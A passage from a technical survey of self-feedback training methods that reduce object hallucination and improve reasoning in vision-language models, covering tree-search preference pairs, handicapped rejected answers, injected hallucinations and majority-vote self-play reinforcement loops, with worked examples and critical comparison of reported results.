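$Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of how good it is to continue from node $s$ with sentence $a$. $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the sentence there. The second term is a bonus for probable sentences that the search has seldom tried. Chen and colleagues set $c = 1$ and define $p$ as the sentence's probability divided by its length to the power 1.25. If the program follows this definition literally, $p$ is about 0.006 for ten tokens with an average probability of 0.8. The bonus would then be tiny, and the search would choose sentences mostly by $Q$.

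Expansion begins when the search reaches a node without branches. The model samples several candidates for the next sentence, and a filter removes those too similar to the others.

Evaluation gives each new node a value that is the sum of a process reward, $r_{\text{proc}}$, and an outcome reward, $r_{\text{out}}$. For the process reward, the model sees the image and the new sentence and answers whether the sentence mentions objects that aren't in the image. $r_{\text{proc}}$ is the probability of "No". For the outcome reward, the model first completes the description by greedy decoding. A program then extracts the objects from the complete text and compares them with the dataset's annotations, which are an external signal. If the text mentions any COCO object missing from the annotations, $r_{\text{out}}$ is zero. Otherwise, the same model grades the description from 0 to 10 for logical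 consistency, fluency and lack of redundancy, and $r_{\text{out}}$ is the grade divided by 10. The node's value therefore lies between 0 and 2.

Backpropagation carries the result back up the tree. If sentence $a$ leads from node $s$ to node $s'$, then

$$Q(s,a) = \text{value}(s') - \text{value}(s) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the average $Q$ of the branches below $s'$, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ discounts later consequences. When a promising opening keeps leading to invented objects, its $Q$ falls.

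Checking a sentence is harder for the model than answering a question about a single object, because a sentence may mention several objects. LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "yes" to full-sentence claims, which would lower the scores of all sentences here. Part of that bias would cancel out because the search compares sentences with each other.

### A small tree

This example uses the same photograph of a red bicycle leaning against a green bench, with a dog underneath and no people. In this example, the model has sampled two openings and two continuations of each, and every description ends after the second sentence. The scores are hypothetical.

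| Node | New sentence | $r_{\text{proc}}$ | $r_{\text{out}}$ | Value | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A red bicycle leans against a green bench. | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| A1 | A dog is lying under the bench. | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 | −0.10 |
| A2 | A backpack is lying on the bench. | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| B | A red bicycle leans against a green bench in a busy park. | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
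| B1 | A few people are walking past. | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| B2 | A man is sitting on the bench. | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.55 |

B passes the sentence check slightly more easily than A, because "busy park" doesn't mention any object that is missing from the image. A search that considered only the current sentence would therefore prefer B. But the word "busy" makes the model more likely to mention people later. When the model completes B greedily, it adds the people walking past, and the gate sets the outcome reward to zero. The greedy completion of A adds the dog and passes.

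This example computes $Q$ with a root value of 0, $\gamma = 1$ and one visit to each continuation. $Q$ is $1.50 - 1.60 = -0.10$ for the dog sentence and $0.60 - 1.60 = -1.00$ for the backpack sentence. Their average is −0.55, so $Q$ for opening A is $1.60 - 0.55 = 1.05$. The same calculation gives 0.35 for B. With these settings, the opening's own value cancels out, and $Q$ is the average value of the nodes below it (1.50 and 0.60 for A).

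OSCAR extracts preference pairs from the tree in two ways. The first compares complete descriptions by the sum of $Q$ along their paths. A followed by A1 has the highest sum ($1.05 - 0.10 = 0.95$) and B followed by B2 has the lowest ($0.35 - 0.55 = -0.20$), so these form a pair. The second follows the best path and compares each sentence on it with its worst alternative if their $Q$ values differ by at least 0.05. This yields two more pairs: A against B and, following A, the dog sentence against the backpack sentence. The descriptions in the latter pair differ only in their last sentence, so the DPO update acts on that sentence alone.

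### Results for OSCAR

Chen and colleagues took images and prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, extracted 120,000 pairs per round and trained LLaVA-1.5 for three rounds. They compared OSCAR with a baseline that used the same hallucination-detection reward but built its pairs by beam search.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B, beam search | 7B, OSCAR | 13B before | 13B, beam search | 13B, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
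| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 49.0 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 44.8 | 35.2 | 5.4 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 14.3 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 31.2 | 27.5 | 17.2 | 30.3 | 24.6 | 8.0 |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 72.2 | 73.1 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| POPE F1 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| MM-Vet | 32.5 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 |

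The share of captions with an invented object fell by 88% for the 13B model, compared with 44% for the 7B model. A better self-check may not explain the larger drop, because before training the 13B model was less accurate than the 7B model on AMBER's yes/no questions and only slightly better on POPE.

There is less evidence on general ability than for CSR, since MM-Vet is the only broad benchmark in the comparison. The 7B model's MM-Vet score rose, which Chen and colleagues cite as a sign that reducing hallucinations didn't lower quality, but the 13B model's score fell by about one point. The quality grade also doesn't reward detail, and both models mentioned fewer of AMBER's annotated objects after training. In one example, the trained model ends its description by saying that the scene "includes everyday objects and personal items", which is unlikely to be wrong but tells the reader little.

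Chen and colleagues describe OSCAR's results as state of the art, but their comparison leaves out CSR. With the 7B model, CSR reached a CHAIR_S of 21.0%, lower than OSCAR's 27.6%, from almost the same starting point. With the 13B model, OSCAR reached 5.4%, far lower than CSR's 28.0%. Neither method is clearly better, because the two papers may differ in their test images and settings, and CSR used only about 13,000 images and prompts per round.

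### How much looking ahead adds

OSCAR's advantage over beam search, already present for the 7B model after one round (32.0% against 38.4%), suggests that looking ahead helps. But the search also needs a good reward. When the sentence check was the only reward, adding the tree search lowered CHAIR_S by just 1.1 points in a one-round test.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, keeping CLIP as the reward and changing only how the search used it. They tested tree search and VisVM, a separate copy of the VLM trained to predict the long-term value of a sentence. Training moves VisVM's predicted value for each sentence toward that sentence's CLIP reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next sentence. The trained model can then estimate a sentence's consequences without generating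 the rest of the description. The table shows results for an unmodified LLaVA-NeXT 7B.

| How the description was chosen | CHAIR_S | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 32.4% | 52% | 63.9% |
| CLIP score of each sentence | 28.4% | 49% | 66.1% |
| Tree search with CLIP scores | 25.9% | 37% | 67.3% |
| VisVM | 26.2% | 39% | 66.8% |

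Tree search lowered CHAIR_S by 6.5 points. Scoring each sentence separately accounts for 4.0 of those points, and looking ahead accounts for the other 2.5, or about 12 captions out of 500. Looking ahead made a larger difference on MMHal-Bench, and neither method achieved its gains by covering fewer objects. Tree search needed about seven times as much computation as VisVM for similar results.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting only the first sentence. They generated six first sentences for each image, selected one with either CLIP or VisVM, and had the VLM complete the description greedily. CHAIR_S was 31.6% with CLIP and 30.9% with VisVM. A single well-chosen opening made little difference, so most of the benefit must come from repeating the selection at every sentence.

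Descriptions chosen this way are also useful for training models newer than LLaVA-1.5. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B on 9,215 of their own descriptions, without preference pairs. With descriptions chosen by CLIP, CHAIR_S fell from 32.4% to 26.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 30.8% to 23.6% for Qwen2-VL. With those chosen by VisVM, it fell further, to 22.6% and 21.4%. Training on the models' greedy descriptions changed CHAIR_S by at most about one point.

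## Building a worse answer on purpose

OSCAR's tree search uses a lot of computation to find out which of two descriptions is better. It takes less computation to have the model answer once under normal conditions and once under a handicap, such as a noisy image or an instruction to imagine things. The handicapped answer is probably worse, so it can serve as the rejected half of a preference pair without anyone judging it.

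The handicap applies only while the model writes the worse answer. DPO training pairs both answers with the original image and an ordinary prompt, so the model learns to avoid the handicapped answer under normal conditions. The label assumes that the handicapped answer is worse, which is wrong if the handicap did no harm. The model also learns little about images if it can identify the rejected answer from its wording alone.

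### STIC: a careful prompt against a misleading one

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension*, call their method STIC. It starts from 6,000 COCO photographs without labels. To get the preferred description, they give the model a long prompt that asks in turn about the main subjects, the setting, the mood, the colors and any symbolic details. The rejected description comes from one of two handicaps, chosen at random:

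- **A misleading prompt.** One of the eight versions reads "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene."
- **A damaged image.** The model gets an ordinary prompt, but the picture has distorted colors or a lower resolution.

GPT-4 drafted the prompts and people filtered the careful ones, so some outside information enters here.

STIC adds a term to the DPO loss. In the notation used earlier, the loss for one pair is

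$$-\log \sigma\bigl[\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l)\bigr] - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x), \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

The second term rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer, which plain DPO doesn't guarantee. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it adds only about 2% to the initial push on the preferred answer. Unlike the DPO term, though, it doesn't fade as the model learns to order the pair.

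In the second stage, the model describes the images in 5,000 examples from its old instruction data. Each description goes in front of the original question, and the model trains on the original reference answer. At test time, the model can also describe an image before answering a question about it.

STIC raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 54.8 to 58.7, or to 57.6 without the description at test time. It raised LLaVA-1.5 7B's average only from 45.3 to 47.0. These benchmarks cover science questions, charts, text in images and mathematics, and none specifically measures hallucination. In a later test on LLaVA-1.5, STIC left hallucination almost unchanged.

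The main ablation removed the rejected descriptions and trained the model on the preferred ones alone.

| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | ScienceQA | TextVQA | LLaVA-in-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.9 | 60.3 | 77.3 |
| Preferred descriptions only | 71.8 | 63.7 | 76.7 |
| Full STIC | 75.3 | 65.2 | 79.2 |

The rejected descriptions clearly help, but without them about half of the gain on ScienceQA and more than two thirds of the gain on TextVQA remain. Some of the remaining gain may come from the second stage, which uses reference answers.

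Deng and colleagues also provide some evidence that the labels are right on average. They had the untrained model describe each image before answering MMBench questions. It scored 60.9 when it wrote the descriptions with the careful prompt, 50.7 with an ordinary prompt and 40.7 with misleading prompts. The careful descriptions were therefore the most useful of the three, although the model scored higher (63.7) with no description. Deng and colleagues did not run this test on descriptions of damaged images.

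### SeVa: the same question about a noisy image

SeVa relies only on damaged images. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took 16,000 pairs of images and questions from LLaVA's training data, mostly about text in photographs and on book covers, and ignored the reference answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered each question once with the original image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The answer based on the original image became the preferred one. The researchers discarded cases where the two answers were identical, which were about half of the total.

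| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 80.1 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 65.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 87.4 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 |

The large gains are on the two benchmarks where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers. The trained models also write longer answers to these questions, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of more detail. Continued training on 102,000 reference answers from the same two sources raised the 7B model's MM-Vet score only to 32.5. Noisy images are unlikely to have taught the model more about reading text than correct answers did, so part of SeVa's advantage probably comes from a fuller style of answer.

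A later comparison partly supports this. Tan, Cao and colleagues, in *Beyond Human Data* (2025), tested the released SeVa model on AMBER. Its descriptions covered slightly more of the annotated objects than those of the original LLaVA-1.5 7B (54.0% against 51.8%), but a slightly larger share of its descriptions contained a hallucination (37.3% against 35.1%). Its accuracy on yes/no questions also rose, from 71.7% to 79.3%, and longer answers can't easily explain that gain.

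The main ablation varied the kind and strength of damage to the image. For the 7B model, mirroring the image raised the MM-Vet score to 33.7, moderate noise to 37.2 and strong noise to 34.6. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the best rejected answers are wrong but plausible. Weak damage often changes nothing important, while strong damage produces answers that the model can already distinguish from good ones.

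### When a damaged image still gives a correct answer

Damaging an image matters only if it removes something the answer depends on. Mirroring makes text hard to read and swaps left and right, but objects stay recognizable. Distorting colors mostly affects claims about color. In one of STIC's examples, the model describes a skier's jacket and the sky as purple after the colors change, so the rejected answer contains real errors. In another, a low-resolution photograph shows a child with a birthday cake, and the rejected description mentions a person, "likely a child", looking at a cake with candles in front of a blurred background. This description agrees with the preferred one but is shorter and vaguer, so the pair teaches the model to write more detail rather than to avoid false claims.

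SeVa's filter removes a pair only when the two answers match word for word. If the model answers "a giraffe" for the clear image and "the animal is a giraffe" for the noisy one, both answers are right, but the pair stays in the training data and trains the model to prefer one phrasing over the other.

The preferred answer may also be wrong. In a test by Tan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 misread the $4 price on a parking meter as $4.25. If it read $3 from a noisy copy of the image, training on that pair of answers would teach it to say $4.25 with more confidence. STIC and SeVa both use the preferred answer as a pseudo-label without checking it.

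Adding noise to the image helps with only some of the errors that come from language habits. A noisy image gives the model less visual information, so the model should rely on habit more often and mention a fork that isn't there because forks usually accompany broccoli. If the model mentions the fork only when the image is noisy, the pair trains it against the error. But if the habit is strong enough that the model also mentions the fork when the image is clear, both answers contain the error and the pair provides almost no signal against it.

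The effect depends on the mix of pairs. Suppose damaging the image makes the answer worse in 60% of pairs, makes it better in 10%, and doesn't change its accuracy in the other 30%. Training then pushes the model toward accuracy about half as strongly as it would with perfect labels. Pairs with equally accurate answers don't oppose this push, but they reinforce whatever style the answers to clear images share.

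One remedy is to rank the rejected answers instead of treating them all as equally bad. *HSCR* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for medical models. It starts from a reference answer and hides 70% of the image vectors to find the words that depend most on the image. It replaces those words to create several rejected answers, some of which may still be partly correct, and ranks them by their similarity to the reference. The model then learns both to prefer the reference and to follow the order among the rejected answers. On closed-ended questions in SLAKE, a medical benchmark, training LLaVA-Med 1.5 only to prefer reference answers over rejected ones raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 57.8%. Training it on the ranking as well raised its accuracy to 63.5%. The reference answers are an external signal, so this isn't pure self-feedback.

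### Questions that the model asks itself

STIC and SeVa take at least some of their data from existing instruction sets. Tan and colleagues start from images alone and have LLaVA-1.5 7B write the questions. Their method, SENA, works as follows:

1. The model writes a question about each image, then looks at the image again to check whether it can answer the question. If it can't, it writes another. For example, "What is the name of the person in the image?" became a question about what the man is carrying on his back.
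2. The model answers this question and a standard request for a description.
3. It revises both answers with its own description as context. The revised answers are the preferred ones.
4. It answers again from a noisy copy of the image, and these answers are the rejected ones.

The revision widens the gap in quality by improving the better description, so the noise doesn't have to be extreme. The loss is DPO plus a term that makes the revised description more probable. SENA averages this term over the length of the description, so for a description of 50 tokens it is about 20 times as strong as STIC's extra term. This adds a substantial amount of ordinary training on the model's own descriptions.

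The ablation started with self-written questions and noisy images, then added each component separately. All trained versions had one round of training on 6,000 images.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, yes/no accuracy | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 71.7% | 31.7 |
| Noisy-image pairs only | 34.4% | 70.4% | 33.7 |
| With the question check | 30.4% | 71.6% | 33.9 |
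| With revised answers | 31.4% | 72.2% | 34.4 |
| With the description term | 30.8% | 74.8% | 33.2 |
| With all three | 25.2% | 75.1% | 34.2 |

The second row comes closest to testing noisy images alone. The noisy images raised the MM-Vet score but hardly affected hallucination. Each of the three additions reduced hallucination more than the noise did. After three rounds, 20.5% of descriptions contained a hallucination.

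The question check helps even though it doesn't verify the answers. A question about a phone that isn't in the image can lead the model to answer falsely from the clear image as well as the noisy one, and DPO would then make one false answer more probable than the other. Tan and colleagues report that one check fixed most of the poor questions, but they give no error rate for it.

### SHAPE: merging several answers into a better one

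*SHAPE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sources of images and questions as SeVa but makes several altered copies of each image, for example with higher contrast, mild noise or lighter shadows. The model answers from each version and then combines the answers into a "comprehensive summary", which becomes the preferred answer. The answer to the original image, which SeVa would prefer, becomes the rejected one.

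The summary is probably better in that it contains more. One altered copy may reveal a sign in the shadows and another a face in the background. But the prompt asks for a comprehensive summary, not just the points on which the answers agree, so the summary can include an object that the model invented for one copy. According to the published formula, the model doesn't see the image when it writes the summary and therefore can't check whether the object is there.

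SHAPE's reported gains are the largest of the five methods. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, MM-Vet rose from 30.5 to 41.8 and POPE from 85.9 to 93.9, while CHAIR_S fell from 48.8% to 19.5%. For DeepSeek-VL2, a newer and larger model, MM-Vet rose from 56.9 to 60.2. In the main ablation, SHAPE scored 4.6 points higher on MM-Vet than SeVa with the same amount of data. That comparison changes two things, because SHAPE adds the summary and makes the plain answer the rejected one.

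These numbers may be unreliable. In the main comparison, all 13 scores for CSR are within 0.1 of those Zhu and colleagues had published for SeVa with randomly cropped images, which looks like a copying error. Chen and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 20.5% for SeVa, less than half the untrained model's 48.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the AMBER test, in which SeVa's descriptions contained hallucinations slightly more often than before training. One passage also reverses the labels, describing the answers from altered images as the rejected ones.

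If the results hold, they raise a question about why SeVa works. Both methods improve MM-Vet scores, although SeVa trains the model toward its plain answers and SHAPE trains it away from them. In both methods, the preferred answers probably say more than the rejected ones. SHAPE's 7B model averages 57 tokens per answer on MM-Vet, more than any other model in the comparison.

### APASI: inserting an invented object

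The methods so far change the conditions and hope for a worse answer. APASI instead adds an error to an answer that the model has already written. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, apply it to 23,000 images from LLaVA's instruction data, without the reference descriptions:

1. The model describes every image, and a program records which objects tend to appear together in these descriptions.
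2. For each description, the program picks a sentence to replace. Later sentences are more likely to be chosen, because hallucinations cluster there.
3. It selects an object that often accompanies the others but is missing from the description, and starts a new sentence with it, such as "There is a table".
4. The model completes the sentence without seeing the image.

The original description is the preferred answer and the altered one the rejected answer. The original may contain errors, but the altered version usually has one more, and most of the text is the same in both.

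By default, the program replaces a fifth of the sentences, typically one. When there are several rounds, it follows a curriculum, replacing 60% of the sentences in the first round, 40% in the second and 20% in the third, so the difference becomes harder to spot.

One round lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 38.1% for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 44.4% to 23.8% for Qwen2-VL 7B, an open model from 2024. Three rounds with the curriculum lowered LLaVA-1.5's score to 31.7%, and one round with 130,000 images lowered it to 23.2%. The ablations are the most informative in this group because they vary how the false sentence is made.

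| How the rejected description was made (LLaVA-1.5 7B) | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% | 13.7% |
| New sentence about a likely object | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| New sentence about a random absent object | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| New sentence, no object specified | 66.7% | 21.0% |
| Object words swapped, no new sentence | 49.6% | 13.5% |

Training made hallucination much worse when no object was specified. Lu and colleagues explain that the model then often writes something true, such as correctly adding that the kite is flying to a description of a man with a kite. Random labeling errors should mostly cancel out, though, so they can't fully account for such a large increase. Without a new object to mention, the model tends to elaborate on objects already in the text, whereas the original sentence it replaces often introduces another object, sometimes an invented one. Preferring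 the original could therefore have trained the model to keep adding objects.

Naming an object reduces the labeling problem but doesn't remove it. The program checks that the object is missing from the description, not from the image, and LLaVA-1.5 leaves out many real objects. If the model describes the red bicycle and the green bench but overlooks the dog, and the program then inserts a dog, the rejected description is the better one. Inserting likely objects carries a higher risk of this than inserting random ones but gave better results, so plausible errors seem to help more than the extra label noise hurts.

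Part of the reduction could also come simply from the model learning to stop introducing objects late in a description. Lu and colleagues found that deleting the fifth sentence from the untrained model's descriptions lowers CHAIR_S to 37.0%, slightly below the result of one round of APASI.

### When style gives the answer away

Swapping single words barely helped because it produced absurd descriptions, such as a man holding a car with long streamers, which a language model can reject without an image. The same problem affects pairs whose answers differ in style.

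Of these methods, STIC makes it easiest for training to lower the loss by discouraging phrases that give away the worse answer and encouraging the preferred answer's standard order, whatever the image shows. In one of its examples, the misleading prompt produces a description of a dinner table that begins to list what "you might imagine" just out of frame. The preferred description covers the subjects, setting and mood in the order the careful prompt requested.

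DPO then quickly gives such a pair much less weight in its updates. Suppose a rejected answer contains ten telltale tokens and training makes each about 20 times less probable. That lowers the answer's log-probability by about 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket in the loss reaches 3, and the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05, although the model may have learned nothing about which objects are in the image.

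Yu and colleagues' experiment with LLaVA-1.5 suggests that this matters in practice, since hallucination fell much further when both answers in a pair came from the same prompt and settings. SeVa keeps the prompt and changes only the image. SENA and SHAPE revise or merge only the preferred answer, which can leave recognizable traces in it. APASI keeps most of the text identical, but each of its false sentences starts from one of 21 templates, such as "In the background, a … can be seen", so the model could learn to avoid those openings.

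A direct test would give a text-only model both answers and measure how often it picks the preferred one. If it did almost as well as a model given the image, training on the pairs would mostly teach style. Lu and colleagues come closest to testing how the pairs affect the trained model. They measured how much LLaVA-1.5's word probabilities change when the image is removed, and found a larger change after APASI training than before. The trained model therefore relies more on the image while it writes, which merely learning to avoid certain phrases wouldn't explain.

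## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

The methods described so far train on pairs of answers and require some basis for judging one better than the other. Questions with short answers, such as a count or a value in a chart, are easier to label. The model answers the same question several times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. This answer is a pseudo-label because nobody has confirmed it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built reinforcement-learning loops on this idea. In most of these loops, the model also writes the questions, so the only input is a collection of images.

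Voting has some advantage over self-judgment on reasoning questions, as it did for most models in Wu and colleagues' geometry tests. But a vote amplifies whatever the model already prefers. If a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and training on it makes the error more common.

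### From several answers to a reward

The calculation is the same in outline across these methods, and Xu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, write it out clearly. One copy of the model, the questioner, writes a question about an image. Another copy, the solver, answers it $M$ times. The agreement score $c$ is the share of answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ that match the most common one, and the difficulty score $d$ follows from it:

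$$c = \frac{1}{M}\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[y_j = a] \qquad d = \min(c,\, 1-c)$$

The difficulty score is zero when all the answers agree, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them agree, and falls again as fewer agree. The questioner earns reward for difficulty, so it learns to ask questions that the solver answers inconsistently but not at random.

The solver then trains on the pseudo-labels with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It writes a new group of $G$ answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't. The group-relative advantage compares each reward with the rest of the group:

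$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

$m$ is the average reward in the group, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits how much one update can change the model. DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer, whereas GRPO can use every answer in the group.

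### One question, eight answers

For the earlier photograph of the red bicycle and the green bench, suppose the questioner asks how many slats the back of the bench has, and the solver gives eight answers. For simplicity, the same eight answers decide the vote and serve as the training group.

| Answer | Times given | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five slats | 5 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Four slats | 2 | 0 | −1.29 |
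| Six slats | 1 | 0 | −1.29 |

The agreement score is 5/8 = 0.625 and the difficulty score is 0.375. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, which gives the advantages in the last column.

If the bench has four slats, this update makes the two correct answers less probable and the five wrong ones more probable. The calculation does not use the picture. If all eight answers had been "five", every reward would have equaled the mean, so every advantage would have been zero and the solver would have learned nothing from the question.

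The loops therefore focus on questions with moderate agreement, where the labels are also less certain. In *VisPlay*, an outside model estimated that 72% of the first round's pseudo-labels were correct, and that share fell in later rounds.

### VisPlay and EvoLMM

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B and to MiMo-VL 7B. It used about 47,000 images, including charts, textbook figures and medical scans, without the questions and answers that came with them. The questioner trains first while the solver stays fixed, then the solver trains while the questioner stays fixed. The questioner's reward is $1-|2c-1|$ (twice the difficulty score) minus a penalty for questions that resemble others about the same image. The solver trains only on questions with an agreement score between 0.25 and 0.75.

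Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLMM*, had less success with an all-or-nothing majority reward. In their set-up, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's scores on five of eight benchmarks and raised none by more than 0.6 points. They replaced it with a graded reward that gives minority answers some credit. Each of five sampled answers earns the share of samples that agree with it, raised to the power 0.7, minus a deduction for wordiness. In the bench example, "five" would earn 0.72, "four" 0.38 and "six" 0.23.

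EvoLMM's questioner earns reward according to the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of samples with answer $a$. The reward follows a bell curve that peaks at $H = 0.90$. The bench question has an entropy of 0.90 and would earn almost the full reward. Training used about 6,000 images of charts, diagrams and geometric figures. Three of the six sources (ChartQA, AI2D and InfographicVQA) also supply test benchmarks, so the model trained on the kinds of pictures it would meet in those tests.

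### The RISE training loop

Xu and colleagues found that an unsupervised questioner drifts toward flawed questions and toward a few easy types, especially counting. RISE adds checks against both:

1. The questioner looks at each of 256 unlabeled images and writes a question, along with the skill it tests. There are six skills, such as fine-grained perception, logical reasoning, and math and counting.
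2. The solver answers each question ten times, which gives the agreement and difficulty scores.
3. A supervisor judges whether the question is well formed, matches its stated skill and has an answer in the image. The supervisor is the solver itself with a different prompt.
4. The questioner's reward is the difficulty score, plus 0.2 if the supervisor approves, plus up to 0.2 if recent questions have neglected that skill. A badly formatted question earns −1.
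5. After five updates, the questioner writes new questions for the solver. The program keeps those with an agreement score between 0.3 and 0.8, provided that the supervisor accepts both the question and the majority answer. It then draws about equally from the six skills.
6. The solver trains on these pseudo-labels for five updates, and the cycle begins again.

The bench question would earn 0.375 + 0.2 = 0.575, but it would get no bonus if counting questions were already common. Older loops such as VisPlay train each role for longer before switching, so the questioner adapts to a solver that is about to change.

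Without the supervisor, this fast alternation eventually left the model worse than it was before training. But the supervisor shares the solver's weights, so a solver that miscounts the slats in most of its answers may well approve the miscount when it acts as supervisor.

### Vision-Zero, a game with a known answer

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids majority labels by having copies of the model play "Who Is the Spy?". Four civilians see an image, and a spy sees a blank one. The players take turns giving verbal clues about the image for two rounds, and the spy has to bluff using the others' clues. The civilians then vote on who the spy is.

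Votes determine the rewards for clues. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for a fellow civilian, the spy gets −0.275, the suspected civilian about −0.01, and each of the other civilians about +0.09. Voters earn +1 for naming the spy, −1 for naming someone else and −0.5 for answering that they don't know. The program assigns the roles, so it can check each vote against the spy's actual identity, which the players can't change by agreeing with each other.

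Training alternates between clues and votes, which seems to matter, since final accuracy on the LogicVista reasoning test was about two points higher than with training on clues alone. Wang and colleagues explain that clue rewards depend on the voters' judgment, so progress stops once the voters can no longer tell the roles apart.

The game needs only 2,000 computer-rendered scenes of simple shapes (CLEVR), 1,000 charts or 1,000 real-world pictures. Thawakar and colleagues describe a version in which the spy saw a copy of the image edited with the help of GPT-4o or Gemini. Unlike a blank image, such edits would add an external signal.

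### How large the gains are

All four groups trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and all four report results on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images.

| Method | What earns the answering model a reward | Starting images | MMMU before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | Matching the majority answer | 47,000 mixed images | 23.1 → 38.3 |
| EvoLMM | Share of samples with the same answer | 6,000 charts, diagrams and figures | 51.1 → 52.0 |
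| Vision-Zero | Votes received, and naming the spy | 2,000 rendered scenes | 54.3 → 58.8 |
| RISE | Matching a majority answer that passed a self-check | 47,000 mixed images | 49.7 → 55.3 |

VisPlay reports by far the largest gain, but its starting score is less than half of what the other groups measured for the same model, and below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. The untrained model probably lost points for how it formatted its answers, and training may have improved its formatting more than its reasoning. When Xu and colleagues ran VisPlay, the MMMU score rose by 3.4 points instead of 15.2, and the score on MATH-Vision, a set of competition problems, fell slightly.

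VisPlay's reported averages also need careful reading. For the 7B model, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.4 to 48.6. For MiMo-VL, He and colleagues report a rise from 43.6 to 45.7, but the plain mean of the seven scores they print falls from 52.4 to 51.3.

Going by the individual scores, Vision-Zero raised the average on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks from 41.1 to between 44.3 and 44.5, depending on which of the three kinds of image it was trained on. Thawakar and colleagues tested the version trained on rendered scenes and found almost no effect. It scored 68.4 on MathVista, against 68.5 for the model without Vision-Zero training, whereas Wang and colleagues report a rise from 68.2 to 72.2.

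EvoLMM's own gains are modest, from 0.6 to 2.7 points across eight benchmarks. Its results on other models are harder to trust because the reported gains are identical for InternVL3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.2 11B: 2.00 points on MathVista, 1.08 on MATH-Vision, 1.30 on MathVerse and 0.99 on MMMU. Independent measurements of three different models would almost never agree that closely.

RISE raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.2 to 52.3 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 53.4 to 57.4 for the newer Qwen3-VL 8B. The largest gain was 8.8 points, for Qwen3-VL 8B on MATH-Vision. A well-controlled loop of this kind can probably add about four points to a model of this size, although no outside group has confirmed this. None of the seven benchmarks measures hallucination in descriptions.

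### Vision-SR1: can the question be answered from the description?

A reward for the final answer gives no direct credit for describing the image correctly on the way there. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, add a reward for the description. The method dates from August 2025, before VisPlay, and it has two passes:

1. The model sees the image and the question. It writes a description of the relevant visual details, then its reasoning, then an answer.
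2. The same model gets the question and the description, but not the image, and answers again. If this second answer is correct, the description earns a reward of 1.

GRPO computes a separate advantage for each pass, and the two carry equal weight in the loss.

Vision-SR1 uses reference answers in both passes, rewarding each answer for matching the reference. The training set has about 47,000 labeled examples from 24 existing datasets. Li and colleagues accurately describe the method as free of external *visual* supervision, since nobody labels the descriptions. But the answer labels are still an external signal, so the method isn't comparable to a loop that starts from images alone.

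The experiments separate the two sources of improvement. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Reward for answers only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
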